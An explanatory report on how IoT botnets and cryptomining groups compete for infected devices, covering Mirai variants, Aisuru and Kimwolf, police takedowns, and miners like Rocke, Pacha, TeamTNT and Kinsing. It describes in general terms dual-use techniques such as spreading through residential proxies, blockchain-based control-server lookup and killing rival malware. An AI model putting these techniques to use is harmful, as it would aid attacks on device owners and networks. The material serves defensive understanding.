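Mirai variants differed in the passwords they tried. The operator of a variant called Masuta added the factory login for an old video recorder and gained 2,645 devices in Vietnam in one day, having had 810 before. Akuma's list included 17 combinations that no other variant used, one of them for a mobile router popular in Japan. Operators soon copied one another's passwords. Those running smaller variants did most of the copying, while the two largest variants relied mainly on passwords that their own operators had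 introduced. But a variant that reached a vulnerable network first tended to keep most of the devices there.

Operators also gained from fixing a mistake in Mirai's defences. The original scanned for Telnet on its usual port (a numbered channel for connections) and on a common alternative, but closed only the usual one after infecting a device. Devices that used the alternative therefore stayed open to rivals, and 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one variant at once. Masuta and a variant called Sora never shared a device with any other variant, apparently because their developers had found and fixed the error.

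Some variants may have crashed the devices they infected. On one network, devices infected with Masuta restarted after an average of 32 minutes, and those with Miori after 106. Infections by Hajime, a peer-to-peer rival, lasted nine times as long as the average there. Devices restarted at different times, which makes a power cut or an organised clean-up a less likely cause. A restart removes the malware, so the operator loses the device, and the next variant to infect it may run better.

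### Whether the botnets could last without operators

Griffioen and Doerr concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out without a constant supply of new infections from operators' own servers. On an average day in early 2018, 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 became clean. Griffioen puts the reproduction number, the average number of further infections each infection causes, at 1.0033.

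That is just above the threshold for a self-sustaining infection, but Griffioen's thesis is inconsistent on whether the botnets were self-sustaining. Its chapter on Mirai says they were not, while its closing discussion calls Mirai "only barely self-sustaining". The figure can't settle the matter, because any population that holds steady has about as many arrivals as departures, whatever causes the arrivals. The daily counts also had standard deviations of more than 18,000, so the third decimal place means little.

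More importantly, the estimate appears to count all new infections, including those that operators started. If operators started just one in a hundred, the bots' own contribution would be about 0.993, below the threshold.

The variants' growth is better evidence that the botnets depended on their operators. Griffioen and Doerr saw sudden jumps, especially in small variants, whereas thousands of bots trying random addresses should bring in new devices at a fairly steady rate. They attribute the jumps to restarts and to operators' loaders. Almost all the variants relied on central loading servers, and the servers that Griffioen and Doerr identified stayed active throughout the study. Variants also tended to lose ground as they got larger, though that correlation was weak (−0.16). I think the evidence supports the botnets' dependence on operators well, but not the exact reproduction number.

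Suppose each bot infects 0.8 others on average, and an operator starts 1,000 infections. Those lead to 800 more, then 640, then 512, and the twentieth round adds only about 12. The total, including the original 1,000, comes to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5,000.

If the operator starts another 1,000 infections in every round, the botnet settles at 5,000 new infections per round. The bots cause 4,000 of these, so to an outsider the botnet looks like a worm that is spreading well on its own. If the operator stops, the next three rounds bring 4,000, 3,200 and 2,560 new infections, and the eighteenth round after the operator stops brings fewer than 100.

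A botnet built like the original Mirai would probably fade faster than that. Its bots find passwords, but the operator's loader infects the devices. If the operator leaves and the loader goes offline, the reproduction number falls to zero, even if the bots keep guessing passwords. Each restart then removes a bot permanently. Routers in the 2018 study stayed infected for only 12 hours on average, although some devices stayed infected for a week or more. If the servers stay on after the operator leaves, the malware can keep spreading until somebody shuts them down or the hosting lapses.

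Two of the 39 variants had shifted infection to the bots themselves, so they did not have this weakness. Peer-to-peer families such as Hajime and Mozi did not depend on one central server for commands.

An abandoned Mirai botnet is likely to disappear, and its devices are likely to join other botnets soon. The devices would still have their factory passwords, and dozens of other variants would still be scanning for them.

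Griffioen and Doerr later tested what happens when bots lose much of their ability to spread. Mirai keeps no record of the addresses it has scanned, so a decoy server can reply to a scan that a bot never sent, and the bot will try to break in. In March and April 2021 they used one inexpensive server to keep bots busy this way. Over 35 days it trapped 48% of the 423,810 infected addresses they saw, and it took up nearly all the password-guessing capacity of the bots it reached.

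Password guessing by a group of long-running infections fell by about half during the experiment and almost doubled soon after it ended. Yet the average time before a device was reinfected rose only from 12.1 to 14.6 hours. If the reproduction number were a fixed 1.0033, losing that much capacity should have made the botnets shrink quickly. Griffioen's explanation is that the bots had far more scanning power than they needed, because most vulnerable devices were already infected. Home routers and providers' equipment also shielded about half of the bots from the decoy, and those bots kept spreading the malware.

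The 2018 finding is narrower than its wording suggests, since it covers only a few months and malware that guessed Telnet passwords. The researchers recognised Mirai by how it built its connection requests, so they would have missed any variant whose author had rewritten that part, though traffic records suggested that they had overlooked only about 3% of the addresses guessing Telnet passwords. The reproduction number is an average across all the variants, so one of them could have been above it for a while. It also counts a device again each time the device restarts and is reinfected, so it describes repeated infection of known devices better than spread to new ones.

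A newly discovered flaw can change the figure quickly, as the router flaw did in November 2016. From the end of 2017, variants increasingly spread through published software flaws as well as factory passwords, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The Mirai family has lasted because new operators have taken up its published code, not because the malware survives without operators. Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, tracked Mirai-like infections from January 2016 to May 2020 and found the family still among the dominant ones. Nearly ten years after the code's release, attackers still widely exploit factory passwords, as Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports, and newer botnets such as Aisuru descend from Mirai.

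### Owari's open database

Competing for devices one at a time was slow, and in 2018 an exposed database offered a much quicker route to some of them. Ankit Anubhav, a researcher at NewSky Security, was investigating attacks on the company's honeypots by Owari, a Mirai variant. *It’s not a joke, Owari botnet operators used root as username*, published by Security Affairs, reports that he checked a server distributing the malware and noticed that its database was reachable from the internet.

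Owari's operator left a default username and password on the botnet's database, the same mistake made by the owners of the devices he was infecting. The Hacker News (2018) reported that the database was connected to the botnet's control server and that anyone could read or change it. It held details of the infected devices and settings for attacks, including how long they could last and how many bots they could use. INCIBE's *Owari botnet control server uses default login credentials*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warned that anybody with access could manage the botnet.

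Anyone who used that access could have taken over the botnet. Anubhav found a second botnet built with a version of Owari, and its database also had weak credentials. A hijacker would probably have gained little. Owari had ranked tenth in Griffioen and Doerr's study a few months earlier, with 2,201 devices, and both exposed servers were soon offline. Anubhav explained that operators often change addresses voluntarily because they expect defenders to flag the old ones. To keep the bots, an intruder would have had to move them to a new control server before the operator did.

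## Aisuru, Kimwolf and the devices left by Rapper Bot, 2025–2026

Most of the Mirai variants that Griffioen and Doerr found in 2018 appeared on no more than 2,000 devices. By September 2025, Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code, had infected about 300,000 routers, security cameras and video recorders. Its operators used them for some of the largest traffic floods on record, and apparently also rented them to criminals who wanted to hide where their own traffic came from. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Rapper Bot, a botnet that customers could hire for similar attacks, competed with Aisuru for vulnerable devices.

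### Who took Rapper Bot's devices

In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged Rapper Bot's alleged operator, and investigators seized its control servers. The infected devices still had the vulnerabilities that Rapper Bot had exploited. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network-security company Netscout, told Krebs on Security that the devices were then divided among the remaining botnets. He said that even after a device was restarted and cleaned, other malware would generally infect it within minutes. One of Aisuru's operators used the name of the man charged in the Rapper Bot case when celebrating an attack.

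This is an expert's account, and Dobbins gave no figures. The estimate that Aisuru had 300,000 devices can't be used to confirm this, because it dates from after the seizure. The botnet's largest attacks grew from about 11 terabits (trillion bits) per second in May to 29.6 in October, which would fit a sudden gain in devices. But its operators had other ways to add devices. In April they reportedly broke into a server that distributed updates for Totolink routers and used it to spread their malware. The October attack also lasted only a few seconds and probably came from several botnets that the same people ran.

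Older measurements make Dobbins's account plausible but suggest a slower takeover. Devices that lost a Mirai infection stayed clean for an average of 33 hours in 2018 and about 12 hours in 2021. Even at that pace, rivals could have taken most of Rapper Bot's devices within a few days of a restart. They might have needed longer to take devices that nobody restarted, if Rapper Bot's malware blocked competitors as Mirai's did.

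### How Kimwolf passed two million devices

In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which mostly infected Android TV boxes, cheap video-streaming devices that sellers often promote as a way to watch pirated channels. Unlike most people starting a botnet, the operators already had hundreds of thousands of bots.

The Chinese security company XLab looked for evidence that the same group ran both Aisuru and Kimwolf. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* describes two Android apps, one carrying Aisuru and the other Kimwolf, signed with the same certificate, which had an invented and very odd name. XLab also found a server whose installation script distributed both. The Aisuru copies used a reporting server that XLab had already linked to the group, which makes it less likely that someone else was using bought or stolen Aisuru code. For several months the two botnets infected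 many of the same devices, but in this case that did not mean two operators were fighting over them.

Kimwolf grew quickly because its operators found a way to reach devices behind home routers. They used residential proxy services, which are meant to let customers reach websites through devices in other people's homes. Many of these services also let customers reach other devices on the same home network, where TV boxes and digital photo frames often accepted commands without a password. Unit 42 notes that some TV boxes ship with a developer tool switched on, which lets anyone who can reach the box install programs.

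The estimates of Kimwolf's size vary, partly because home internet addresses change:

- XLab gained control of one of Kimwolf's domains at the start of December 2025 and saw about 1.83 million addresses connect on its busiest day. It estimated that more than 1.8 million devices were infected, since it could see only part of the botnet and some devices were switched off.
- The security company Synthient was seeing more than 2 million devices by early January, two-thirds of them unprotected TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026).
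- US prosecutors later gave a figure of over a million, in a statement that Alaska Native News published.

All three are minimum figures, so they don't conflict. XLab's count from its busiest day is a useful check because unknown parties took down some of Kimwolf's other domains that day, and bots that could no longer reach those domains tried XLab's instead.

The operators mostly sold access to the devices' internet connections, and 96.5% of the orders XLab recorded were for bots to carry other people's traffic. The operators also installed ByteConnect, a commercial program that pays app developers for the use of their users' connections. Its website advertised $490 a month for 10,000 users if 70% agreed to take part. At that rate, XLab calculated, 1.8 million devices would earn $88,200 a month. Criminals don't need owners' consent, however, and if every device took part, the total would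 be $126,000. Both figures are rough because XLab did not measure how many devices ran ByteConnect or what the operators received.

Synthient warned 11 proxy services about the flaw and published its research on 2 January 2026. Most of the services then stopped customers from reaching other devices on home networks. These fixes slowed Kimwolf but did not make the TV boxes any safer, and other operators soon copied its way of spreading. Another botnet, JackSkid, also searched home networks for devices to infect.

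### The Badbox 2.0 screenshot

Kimwolf's operators may also have gained access to Badbox 2.0, a much larger botnet. In July 2025, Google sued 25 unidentified people over Badbox 2.0, which it described as more than ten million Android devices used for advertising fraud. The malware was preinstalled on some of the devices, and others got it from apps that their owners installed.

In January 2026 a former associate of two alleged Kimwolf administrators, Dort and Snow, gave the journalist Brian Krebs what appeared to be a screenshot of Badbox 2.0's control panel. It lists seven authorised users, six of them with email addresses from the Chinese service QQ. The seventh, ABCD, was logged in. The source told Krebs on Security (2026) that ABCD was Dort, who had somehow added himself to the list.

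Krebs doubted the story until he looked into the QQ addresses. One was the contact address for Chinese companies whose websites the security firm HUMAN had connected to Badbox 2.0 in March 2025. An unusual password that the owner of another address had reused led Krebs to the person who first registered a different domain on HUMAN's list. The remaining four appeared to belong to people in China, but Krebs found no link between them and those companies.

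These connections make it likely that the panel was real, but a careful hoaxer could have started from HUMAN's published list and found suitable email addresses in the same records that Krebs used. The connections also provide no evidence about the ABCD account. The claim that Dort owned it and had no permission to be there comes from a single source.

The source said Dort could use the panel to install Kimwolf directly on Badbox's TV boxes. This would have been useful in January, when the proxy services were closing Kimwolf's usual route. But Krebs does not identify any device that received Kimwolf this way, and the source did not know how Dort had got into the panel.

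If the source was right, this was a precarious takeover, because Badbox's operators still had their own accounts and could delete the intruder's. Krebs sent the screenshot to the QQ addresses when he asked their owners for comment, so the operators probably found out about the intrusion. The FBI planned to avoid this problem with Qakbot by installing a new key that would lock out the original administrators.

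### Kimwolf's defences against rivals and police

Kimwolf's operators protected their own botnet more carefully, using a form of command signing. A Kimwolf bot checks a signature from the control server at the start of each connection, whereas Conficker's bots checked one on each program they received. XLab says Kimwolf's author designed this check to stop others from taking over the network.

XLab registered the domain before Kimwolf's operators did, and well over a million bots contacted it every day. As with Conficker's domains, control of the domain let XLab count the bots but not command them. The operators then moved the botnet to new addresses, and the number contacting XLab fell to around 200,000 a day.

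Signing did not help when unknown parties took down Kimwolf's domains, which happened at least three times by mid-December. On 12 December the operators began storing their control servers' location in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a public record that thousands of computers keep copies of. Each bot looks up a name in the directory, reads a short text entry and works out the server's address from it. If the operators lose a server, they can edit the entry to point to another. There is no domain registrar that a court can order to remove the name.

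On 3 February 2026, Unit 42 found a newer version of Kimwolf, v7, with more ways to reach its operators. It tries, in random order, five public services that can read the Ethereum directory. If the lookup fails, it contacts a server on Tor, a network that hides its servers' locations.

The signature check makes it harder for outsiders to command the bots. The Ethereum entry makes the bots harder to cut off from their operators, but police can still seize the control servers if they can find them. Because the bots have to be able to read the entry, researchers can read it too and use it to look for the operators' latest servers.

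Neither defence stops a rival from evicting Kimwolf from a TV box that accepts commands without a password.

The developers also made version 7 more dependent on its operators. Unit 42 found that the developers had removed the code that searched for and broke into new devices, and left that job to separate programs. If the operators stopped running those programs, the botnet would shrink as owners replaced or cleaned their TV boxes. The original Mirai depended similarly on its loader.

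### Seizing four rivals at once

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized domains and servers used by four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had been competing for the same kinds of devices and had together infected more than three million of them.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the US government attributed more than 200,000 attack orders to Aisuru, at least 90,000 to JackSkid, more than 25,000 to Kimwolf and about 1,000 to Mossad. XLab had counted 1.7 billion attack orders from Kimwolf in three days of November 2025, so XLab and the government were evidently counting different things. The government's figures may still be useful for comparing the four botnets, but they are a poor guide to how many devices each one had.

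The security company Bitsight had been recording Aisuru's orders since February. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* gives an average of 1,559 attack orders a day over about three weeks before the seizure. On 19 March the number fell overnight from 686 to zero. After Aisuru returned, it averaged 521 orders a day, a third of its earlier rate, with several interruptions lasting days.

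Bitsight calls the gap a three-week blackout, although its own dates, 19 March to 15 April, are almost four weeks apart. Bitsight had also lost its connection to Aisuru's servers, and it regained one only after finding a new copy of the malware that used a different domain. Aisuru may therefore have resumed attacks before Bitsight could see them.

The operators began looking for replacements almost at once. Aisuru's bots found their control servers through a text entry attached to an ordinary domain. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight saw 133 server addresses in use, 123 of them new. The registrar then suspended the domain, although the operators had paid for it until June. Bitsight last saw it working around 27 March, eight days after the seizure. Those eight days may have helped the operators keep some of their bots. From April onwards they usually had only about one active server a week.

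Attack orders are an imperfect measure of what Aisuru lost. Almost all (98%) were for 60-second attacks, a common length when operators sell attacks to customers, so a fall in orders could mean fewer customers, fewer bots or both. In April police also took control of the domains of nearly four dozen attack-for-hire services, which may have reduced demand just as Aisuru was coming back. The earlier average also covers a short period, including a day with 3,131 orders. The seizure clearly interrupted Aisuru, but the figures don't show that it lost two-thirds of its devices.

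Aisuru's operators still did better than Rapper Bot's, whose devices, if Dobbins is right, went to other botnets. One likely reason is that police had arrested Rapper Bot's alleged operator, while someone with access to Aisuru was free to set up new servers. Another is that Aisuru faced less competition for its devices. Rapper Bot's devices became available while Aisuru was growing rapidly, whereas three of Aisuru's competitors lost their servers on the same day Aisuru did, leaving them poorly placed to take its devices. With only two cases, it is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

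It is also unclear whether Aisuru's operators recovered their old bots or infected new ones. Bitsight counted orders and servers, which don't show who controlled a device in February. The newer botnets that had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading may have taken over some of Aisuru's devices.

### Kimwolf after the arrest

On the day of the seizure, Canadian police also searched the Ottawa home of a man they suspected of being Dort. US prosecutors charged him in April, and Canadian police arrested him, then 23, on 20 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that he also faces charges in Canada. By August he had been sent to the United States, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

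Kimwolf continued to operate after his arrest. Bitsight found it searching home networks from at least 5 June. At the end of that month, Aisuru's operators ordered their bots to look for Android devices that would accept commands, and to install a program on them that carries other people's traffic. On 7 July Bitsight saw Kimwolf do the same, with the same program and the same relay server. At least one other person could evidently still direct the two botnets. Like Kimwolf, the program looks up its control servers on Ethereum first, and uses ordinary domains only if that fails. Bitsight could not explain why the operators wanted it on devices that could already carry traffic for them.

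Unit 42 found version 7 of Kimwolf more than six weeks before the March seizure, and describes its additional control channels as a response to the losses of December 2025. CyberScoop's headline, which calls Kimwolf "rebuilt to survive takedowns", could wrongly suggest that the developers wrote version 7 after the seizure. Bitsight's record of Kimwolf's activity in June and July is better evidence that the botnet survived March. CyberScoop considers it unclear whether the original developers made version 7, while Unit 42 treats it as the same group's work.

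Bitsight had seen no new attack orders from Aisuru when it published its findings, which cover events up to early July. By November, Kimwolf had broken into much smaller botnets, partly because of the proxy services' repairs, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Network operators found attacks from these smaller botnets much easier to handle.

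The same article covers Google's action against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put malware on its own products and sold criminals the ability to install their own, the same kind of access that Dort had allegedly taken from Badbox 2.0. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it had used legal action to take down Videostrong's control domains and servers. It expected this to cut the botnet off from at least ten million more infected devices, but warned that Videostrong's customers had other ways to distribute their malware.

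## Cryptocurrency miners that compete for the same servers

Kimwolf's operators mostly sold the use of internet connections, and one connection can carry several customers' traffic at once. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency need the processor instead. A single mining program can keep a processor fully busy, so a second miner on the same machine takes income from the first. Since at least 2018, groups that mine on other people's servers have built their malware to find and remove one another's.

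### What a second miner costs

Miners make enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes, at a calculation set by the cryptocurrency's network. Most join a pool, which combines many computers' work and pays each participant's account, or wallet, according to its share. Criminals usually choose Monero, which ordinary processors can mine reasonably well. Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues explain in *A Floating Battleground* that this is less profitable than mining with graphics cards, but it suits criminals because the machine's owner pays for the electricity.

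Fiser and Oliveira measured mining income for *Tracking the Activities of TeamTNT*, a study of one such group. Their six-core desktop computer made about 1,000 hashes a second and earned 0.0005 Monero in a day. If a second miner took half the processor, each would make about 500 hashes a second and earn about 0.00025 Monero a day, so either operator could double their income by deleting the other's program.

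Two programs that quietly copy passwords can share a computer more easily. Each gets the complete set, and neither needs much processor time.

Each machine earns very little, so sharing machines with a rival matters most across a whole botnet. Fiser and Oliveira found wallets through which TeamTNT had earned 17.86 Monero in a year, worth between about $1,100 and $3,800. At the test computer's rate, earning that much would take about 98 machines mining all year. If a rival had taken half of each machine's mining capacity, TeamTNT would have needed 196. The actual number of machines was probably higher, because the infected machines were generally slower than the test computer. Electricity for the same amount of mining would have cost almost $12,000, several times what the coins were worth.

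A rival can also get a hidden miner noticed. Some groups limit their miner's processor use so that the cloud provider doesn't warn the customer, but another miner running at full speed would set off the warning anyway.

Mining starts earning money within hours, whereas criminals who steal information usually wait longer to be paid. A miner also needs no further instructions once it is running. Fuentes and colleagues point out that it can earn a profit even if the attacker has no control server and no way for the miner to survive a restart. Attackers therefore have reason to compete for a server even if they can hold it only briefly.

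### Rocke and Pacha

Rocke, a group based in China, broke into Linux servers through known flaws in business software. A script that Cisco Talos described in 2018 searched the running programs for other miners by name and killed them. Unit 42's *Malware Used by Rocke Group Evolves to Evade Detection* describes samples from October of that year that also added firewall rules against other mining malware and uninstalled five security and monitoring products made by the cloud providers Alibaba and Tencent.

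Pacha, a rival group, used broader methods. Sanmillan (2019), in *Technical Analysis*, described how its malware first killed every program on a list of known miners, then anything running from the server's temporary folders, apparently to catch miners missing from the list. It also removed all permissions from files in places where other intruders were known to leave backdoors. If it found its own group's malware already running, it stopped, and Sanmillan suggested that defenders might use this check as a vaccine.

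In a second *Technical Analysis* that May, Sanmillan (2019) reported that Pacha's list now included file names used by Rocke. The malware also carried dozens of internet addresses and changed the server's settings so that traffic meant for them went back to the server itself. This cut off any rival malware on that server that relied on those addresses, even if Pacha had failed to delete it, but did not affect other servers.

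Sanmillan based his conclusion on these lists, in which he recognised some of the addresses as Rocke's. Six of them also appear in a table of Rocke's infrastructure that Unit 42 published later in 2019, which supports him, although an address can serve more than one website. The lists are good evidence of what Pacha's developers intended, but they don't show how often Pacha's and Rocke's malware infected the same server, or which group kept it. CERT-EU's *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019) describes the two groups as waging war on one another, but it draws on public reports and adds no independent evidence.

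Neither group seems to have repaired the flaws it used. Unit 42 lists twelve steps in Rocke's routine, including removing rivals and setting the firewall rules, but no repairs. Sanmillan doesn't mention any by Pacha either. By January 2021, Rocke had also changed how it handled the firewall. Its new malware, Pro-Ocean, deleted rivals and erased all the server's scheduled tasks so that the rivals couldn't restart, but according to Unit 42 it then switched off the firewall to give itself full internet access.

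Rocke survived the contest. Unit 42 found that 28.1% of the cloud environments it surveyed had connected to a known Rocke domain between December 2018 and June 2019. Fishbein (2021) described another new version of Rocke's malware in *Rocke Group Actively Targeting the Cloud*. Unit 42 said the conflict had lasted nearly two years and noted that researchers had written little about Pacha's recent activity. Pacha may have lost, but it may also have renamed its tools or attracted less attention.

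### Kinsing and TeamTNT

Kinsing became known in early 2020 for attacking servers that ran Docker, a system for packaging programs in separate compartments called containers. Some administrators had left Docker's control interface open to the internet, so anyone could start a container on their servers. TeamTNT, a largely German-speaking group that announced its campaigns on Twitter, exploited the same mistake.

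Fiser and Oliveira had been running decoy Docker servers since 2019 and watched TeamTNT's scripts become more aggressive. One set, which they call "Kinsing Killer", searched for traces of Kinsing and disabled them. The security company Cysiv (2020) found that TeamTNT's malware looked for any program named "kinsing" and reported it to the group's control server. Fuentes and colleagues think TeamTNT may at first have sought out servers that Kinsing had already infected, much as Doomjuice relied on machines infected with MyDoom.

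To protect its access, TeamTNT created its own user accounts on infected servers, with a cryptographic key that let it log back in, and disabled the commands for shutting down or restarting the machine. These measures did not fix the weaknesses it had used to break in. Cysiv found that the malware cleared the firewall's rules and disabled several common firewalls, which if anything made the server easier for the next intruder to reach. TeamTNT evidently knew that the weaknesses remained, because it left messages offering victims free help with them.

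The campaign did not drive Kinsing out. From January to August 2021, Fuentes and colleagues recorded about as much activity from TeamTNT in a month as from Kinsing in a day. In November 2021, TeamTNT announced it was disbanding. Cysiv (2021) reported that Kinsing's malware also removed competitors. Kinsing could exploit more flaws than any other group in the comparison.

Fuentes and colleagues observed a rare case of eviction as it happened, in a contest between Kinsing and another group, 8220. On one server they watched, 8220 broke in seven times within a few days but never stayed longer than 13 minutes. Kinsing had started giving its files random names, scattering copies across folders and deleting its setup files, so 8220's script could no longer find it, while Kinsing's next update removed 8220.

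Most of these scripts, like a primitive antivirus program, search for names the developers already know, so a rival who changes a name is safe until someone updates the list. Kinsing's random names made such updates useless. But 8220 could break in seven times only because the server was still vulnerable, so Kinsing kept control by repeatedly removing 8220's malware.

The groups fought over servers but also took code from one another. Unit 42 says that Rocke started from a copy of 8220's published code, and that TeamTNT copied Kinsing's method of removing Alibaba's security software. But Cysiv describes Kinsing as mainly an evolution of TeamTNT's malware.

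### Taking the income and leaving the miner

A variant of Satori, a botnet built on Mirai's code, appeared in January 2018, and its operator had found a way to profit from other people's mining machines without removing anything from them. 360 Netlab's *Art of Steal* (2018) describes how the variant looked for computers running Claymore Miner, a popular program for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Older versions of Claymore Miner could be managed remotely without a password.

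The malware first queried the program for its mining status. It then replaced a file to switch the program to a different mining pool and wallet, and restarted the computer. The miner kept running on the owner's hardware and electricity, but the earnings went to Satori's operator.

Researchers at 360 Netlab read the new wallet's address from a captured copy of the malware and used it to follow the payments. By 16 January, eight days after the variant appeared, the wallet had received one ether (Ethereum's currency) and had another 0.76 pending. Over the previous two days, the machines paying into it had averaged 1,606 million hashes a second. That figure measures the hijacked mining power, not the number of computers involved.

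Satori's operator changed the wallet address in miners that already worked, so there was no need to install one suited to each machine and no reason to delete the existing one. An intruder who could edit the settings of a rival criminal's miner could divert the rival's income in the same way. This control is fragile, however, because an owner who noticed that the payments had stopped could restore the old address, as could anyone else who found the same opening.

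### Eviction in 2025 and 2026

Recent malware still removes rivals. In December 2025 attackers began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in software used to build many websites. Security testers were behind most of the successful break-ins that Microsoft saw, but real criminals mostly delivered mining software. ELLIO's *React2Shell in the Wild* (2025) describes one miner, caught on decoy servers, that came with a separate program for killing competitors. That program's targets included the rival campaign Rondo and anything called "xmrig", the usual name of the most common Monero miner. The attackers' own copy of the same miner was safe because they had given it another name.

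The security flaws that let attackers into a server often remain unfixed. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a server on which attackers repeatedly installed mining software, most likely through the same flaw each time.

Some attackers now block the entry point they used so that others can't follow them in. In August 2025, Gilvarg (2025) found malware that entered through an exposed Docker interface and then had the firewall block that interface, repeating the instruction every minute. The attackers kept a separate way in for themselves. Gilvarg had not seen earlier versions of the malware block the interface. *Off Your Docker* also reports that the malware contained functions that seemed designed to find and remove other attackers' containers. A version reported two months earlier had installed a miner, but this one did not, and Gilvarg suspected that its developers were preparing a larger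 botnet.

Using the firewall to keep competing botnets out was rare in the one large collection of malware samples for which a count exists. *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) reports that 8 of 4,077 samples, or 0.2%, did so. The samples were malware for connected devices, not specifically miners, and the count leaves out other methods of exclusion, such as shutting down the login service, as Mirai does.

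Some malware removes rivals for reasons other than competition for processor time. PCPJack, which researchers found in April 2026, steals passwords and access keys from cloud servers but doesn't mine cryptocurrency. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* (2026) reports that the malware begins by deleting the tools of the group TeamPCP, including its miners, and sends its operator a report on whether it has replaced them. SentinelLABS thinks a former member of TeamPCP could be responsible, but has no evidence of this. There may also be a commercial reason. If two thieves hold the same password and one uses it carelessly, the owner may change it and lock both out. Thieves who plan to use or sell what they steal therefore have less reason to share a server than spies who only want to read it.

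The proportion of miners that remove rivals is much harder to establish. SentinelLABS says that nearly all moderately sophisticated cloud campaigns install a miner at some point, but gives no figure for eviction. In 2020, Trend Micro described searching for competitors as a normal part of how the mining malware it analysed worked. But Outlaw, one of the five groups that Fuentes and colleagues compared, had the same kind of removal scripts as the others and rarely needed them, because it mostly guessed passwords and so reached different servers. Kek Security shared targets with Kinsing and 8220 but seldom tried to remove any rivals.

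Published samples probably make fighting between miners look more common than it is. Researchers tend to write about malware that does something notable, and TeamTNT got far more attention than its share of infections warranted. Many samples also come from decoys that are deliberately easy to break into, so they attract several groups at once. Even on decoys, most traffic is routine. GreyNoise found that the React2Shell attacks were mostly near-identical probes, with far fewer attempts to make money.

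Copied code also makes it harder to tell which miners are competing. In 2019 Trend Micro found a script that deleted a long list of other miners and malware and was almost identical to one from an older family, KORKERDS. ELLIO likewise concluded that the React2Shell attackers had reused everything except the method of breaking in. A hundred samples with the same list of rivals may reflect one developer's decision to fight them, and some of those rivals may have disappeared years ago.

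## Hajime and Mozi, two botnets that ran without visible direction

Hajime and Mozi, two peer-to-peer botnets of routers, cameras and video recorders, depended on their operators much less than most of the botnets described so far. Each kept infecting devices for years after its last known update, whereas Mirai variants would probably have died out if operators had stopped starting new infections. Chinese police arrested Mozi's author or authors in 2021, but the botnet kept spreading for two more years before someone sent its bots an order that shut most of them down.

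### Finding other bots through BitTorrent

BitTorrent lets people download files from one another's computers. The computers jointly maintain a public directory of who has each file, with no central server. Every file and every computer has a long number, and the computers whose numbers are closest to a file's number keep the list of who can supply it. Anyone can join, look up a file or add an entry.

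Hajime's bots use the directory much as ordinary members do. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues describe the daily routine in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). At midnight, each bot combines the name of a file with the date and turns the result into a number. All the bots get the same number, so they look in the same place, which changes every day. The directory returns the addresses of other bots that have the file. The bot downloads the file from one of them and adds its own address to the list.

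The file lists the latest versions of Hajime's two programs, one for communicating and one for finding new devices to infect. If either version is newer than the bot's copy, the bot finds and downloads it in the same way.

Mozi uses the directory mainly to find other bots. Each bot gives itself a number that starts with a run of eights so that the bots can recognise one another among ordinary BitTorrent users. Each bot also keeps a list of 128 others. When one of these asks for contacts, the bot replies about a third of the time with the operator's current instructions instead. Orders spread slowly this way. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, calculated that a request for instructions was four times as likely to succeed in Hajime. But each Mozi bot supplies the malware to the devices it infects, so Mozi has no loader for police to seize.

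Both botnets are harder to block because they share a directory with the public. Herwig and colleagues considered having BitTorrent's software refuse the numbers that Hajime looks up. But Hajime's operator could then have told the bots to look up the numbers of other people's files, and the software would have refused those too.

Anyone can join either botnet, so both rely on command signing. 360 Netlab worked out how Hajime's bots set up encrypted connections and joined the network with its own program. It still couldn't issue orders because, as its *Is Hajime botnet dead?* explains, each bot verifies a signature on every file before running it. Mozi's bots check their instructions against two public keys built into the malware. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* reports that two cryptocurrency miners that had joined Mozi's network contained the same two keys. The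 company concluded that Mozi's developers had also written the miners, unless someone had leaked the private key.

Both botnets also close infected devices to rivals. Hajime blocks four ports that other malware uses to get in, including the standard Telnet port, and Mozi adds its own firewall rules. Mozi also copies itself into the device's startup folders, so on most devices it runs again after a restart.

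### Hajime's author

Edwards and Profetis (2016) published the first report on Hajime 16 days after Mirai's source code appeared. They chose the name, Japanese for "beginning", to go with Mirai, which means "future". The malware's author evidently read the report and by April 2017 had fixed the bugs it described. By then the bots were also displaying a message signed "Hajime Author".

The message, reproduced in Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017), described the author as "just a white hat, securing some systems". A white hat is a hacker with good intentions. Hajime's behaviour was partly consistent with this. It had no code for attacking websites, and Kaspersky's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet* reported in April 2017 that nobody had seen it used for anything malicious. Herwig and colleagues still knew of no attacks two years later.

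Symantec pointed out that Hajime's author could open a command line on any infected device and add new functions at any time. Herwig and colleagues later found that when the author released a new version of the main program, nearly all the bots that could use it switched at the next midnight. In April 2018 the author's message changed to a version of Archimedes' boast that "with a lever I will move the whole world".

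The protection was also temporary because, like Mirai's, it disappeared when the device restarted. Symantec expected devices to pass from one family of malware to another with each restart until someone updated their built-in software.

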